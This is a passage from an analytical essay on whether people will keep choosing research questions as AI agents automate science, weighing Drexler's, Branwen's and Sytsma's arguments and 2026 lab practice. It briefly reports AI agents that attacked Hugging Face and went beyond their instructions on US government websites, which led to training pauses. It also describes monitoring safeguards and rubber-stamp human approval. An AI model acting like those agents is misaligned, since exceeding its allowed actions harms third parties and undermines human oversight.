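But choosing a chess move is more like choosing the next experiment than choosing a research question. The aim of chess never changes, and players learn within hours who chose better, whereas it may take years to find out that a research question was poor. The work that people kept longest was preparing openings. They do it before the game, when nobody is waiting for them, and it is the part of chess that most resembles deciding what to investigate.

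People can lose control without anyone formally taking it away. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure was leading the pilots to approve decisions automatically. A scientist who had to approve 100 AI-proposed questions in an eight-hour day would officially still be choosing, but would have less than five minutes for each question.

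### Learning faster by choosing experiments

Branwen's other argument is that an AI that chooses its own observations can learn more from each one. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 units, and researchers want to find that dose to within one unit. Testing every whole-number dose would take about 1,000 tests. Testing the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half must contain the answer, and so on, takes about ten.

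A person could use the same method, but if each of the ten decisions took a day, the work would take ten days longer. It makes more sense to let the AI choose the doses. Someone still has to decide that the toxic dose is worth finding, and this argument gives no reason to think an AI would make that decision better. Branwen's example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, has the same limit. The program first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that never appeared in human games, but people had chosen the game it played.

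Branwen also points out that an agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool. Similarly, a laboratory that lets AI choose its questions could still let people choose whenever they would choose better. This works only if the laboratory can tell when people would choose better, which is hard without good records of which past questions were worth asking.

### Why people might keep the big decisions

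Drexler accepts that competition will push people out of fast decisions such as guiding missiles or trading shares, which he calls tactical. He expects them to keep strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is less hurry and people may disagree about what counts as success. He reasons that an AI able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

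People can choose a strategy slowly and still respond fast. Governments have spent decades planning and revising US nuclear strategy, yet it provides for immediate counterstrikes. A laboratory could likewise decide in advance what its machines should do after each likely result. Drexler suggests that if something unexpected happens and time is short, a person could quickly choose from a list of good options.

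Research choices at the four levels described at the start differ in how strategic they are.

| Choice | Tactical or strategic? | Time a rival saves by letting AI choose |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Strategic, since one aim can guide years of work | Almost none |
| Question | Strategic if the answer takes months or years, closer to tactical if it takes hours or days | From less than 1% to nearly all of the turnaround |
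| Hypothesis | Tactical if tests are quick and cheap | Little in drug trials, much more in computing |
| Next experiment | Usually tactical, but strategic for a large clinical trial | Half the total in the earlier 100-day example |

So Drexler's argument supports letting humans choose the aims in every field and the questions in most of medicine. It is weaker for questions in mathematics or AI research, where answers come quickly. Letting people pick from a list of options would help there. If picking took 15 minutes, a question that takes five days to answer would take only 0.2% longer, but one that takes three hours would take 8% longer.

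However, people who choose quickly may choose badly. If the options differ mainly in how likely they are to work, and the AI predicts that better than the person, overruling it makes the science worse. Overruling the AI doesn't have this drawback when the options differ in what they achieve, like the cheap drug and the better but slower one in the liver fibrosis example. Drexler proposes that AI systems present such options with their costs, benefits and risks, and let people weigh them.

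He adds that giving up decisions at higher and higher levels brings growing risks and shrinking benefits, so senior decision-makers will probably keep their authority unless someone forces them out. If laboratories are competing, that someone could be an investor or funder who prefers the faster one.

### How large is the prize?

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI agents can fully replace both, and investment in computing power creates more agents. The two economies start identical in 2025. Sytsma simulated each 1,000 times up to 2045, randomly varying the uncertain assumptions.

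Average growth was 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a minority of simulations with explosive growth raised this average. At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6%, its economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grew faster because the agents were few and inefficient.

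These figures greatly overstate what people would give up by keeping only the choice of questions. Tool World also bars AI from doing any job by itself, in factories and offices as well as laboratories, and its AI raises a researcher's output by 90% at most. Based on the survey of eight biomedical researchers, scientists who only chose questions and left all the execution to AI could start about 19 times as many projects as before. That arrangement is much closer to Agent World than to Tool World.

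How far ahead rivals who let AI choose would pull depends on how productive the agents become. In Sytsma's model, growth takes off when agents make up more than 90% of researchers. If each agent did as much research as one person, a workforce that was 90% agents would do ten times as much research as its human members alone, and those people could still choose all the questions. If each agent did as much as ten people, the workforce would do 91 times as much, and people couldn't supply questions fast enough to keep the agents busy.

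The model can't show this happening because it adds human and AI research together, so a shortage of human questions never holds the agents back. Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World would grow much more slowly if human and AI labour depended on each other.

The model's results suggest why people would be reluctant to wait. If agents became able to multiply themselves a year earlier, the median gain would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or 5% for each month. But Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and leaves out trade, the spread of technology and rivalry between countries. The results therefore give a rough estimate of the gain from having such agents sooner, but they don't show whether a country that held back would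 stay behind or could buy or copy what others discovered.

### Which choices are laboratories giving up?

By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher that can set its own research questions, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). The article also reports that by September 2026 the company considered that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

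In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday are comparable, people still did about a quarter of the work, measured by effort rather than results. Unless people spent nearly all of their time choosing questions, the company could automate much more before human choice became its main limit.

Differences between researchers also suggest that many of them could direct more work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Some of the extra spending may be wasteful, but the heaviest users evidently run many more agents.

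At Google DeepMind, agents already choose some of the experiments for the next Gemini model. Anthropic's automated safety researchers chose their own methods and, in many runs, their own directions. People had set the aim in both cases. This roughly fits Drexler's distinction, which would predict that people hand over the frequent decisions first. However, all three companies do AI research, where answers come quickly, and they have their own AI agents to use. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a university biology department will do.

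### Delays that AI developers have accepted

Developers have sometimes accepted a delay that their rivals did not. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It paused again in September, amid reports that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

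The first pause alone took up about 4% of a year. If a person spent a day choosing each question and each answer took 25 days, the choosing would use about the same share of time. So a company in a close race will accept a loss of this size, at least after a public failure and under pressure from lawmakers. It might not accept the same loss every year to keep people choosing the questions.

The competitive cost of the pauses is hard to judge. OpenAI still released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping releases altogether.

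OpenAI also introduced a safeguard that Drexler would call monitoring, and it should cause little delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that software alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. The work can continue while they check, so a false alarm that they clear in time need not delay it.

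OpenAI's leaders do not expect restraint by one company to be enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) reports that Pachocki expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki's view that OpenAI will hold back by itself when necessary but cannot solve the problem alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading laboratories and for government measures that change their incentives.

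Governments feel the same competitive pressure. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. But Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

### What if rivals publish their results?

Two laboratories can both use the same discovery, unlike two trading firms, which can't both profit from the same trade. In the example at the start of this section, the faster laboratory produces 42 more answers a year than the slower one. If it keeps its answers secret, it will be 84 ahead after two years. If it publishes each answer after three months, the slower laboratory is missing only the latest 18 at any time, and can use the rest when choosing its own questions.

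A laboratory where humans still choose the questions can use a rival's discoveries only if it can read and trust what the rival publishes, which the backlog of unread proofs makes doubtful. If it can, science as a whole loses little when one laboratory keeps humans in charge of its questions, because the rival's discoveries are still available to everyone.

A laboratory where humans choose the questions may lose out by being slower, even though it can read its rivals' results. Scientists usually get credit for being first, and patents usually go to whoever applies first. If funders reward whoever publishes first or most, they may move their money to laboratories that let AI choose. Competition for grants and jobs would then remove human choice. Funders could prevent this by rewarding something else, such as the importance of a question.

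The faster laboratory's lead also depends on how good its questions are. With 72 answers to the other's 30, it stays ahead as long as its average answer is worth more than 42% as much.

Secrecy matters most when each answer makes later research more productive. If every answer improved a laboratory's tools by 1%, 30 answers would improve them by 35% and 72 by 105%. AI companies can build on their results in this way because they use their own models for research, and they can keep their methods secret. The competitive argument is therefore strongest for them, and much weaker for a university laboratory that publishes its work and waits months for each experiment.

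Rules that apply to every competitor can remove the advantage of skipping a human step. Drexler notes that law, regulation and institutional rules typically require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical treatment. A drug company can't get ahead by ignoring an ethics committee, because its rivals need approval too. But they could all comply with a rule that a person must approve each experiment and still let AI choose which experiments to propose.
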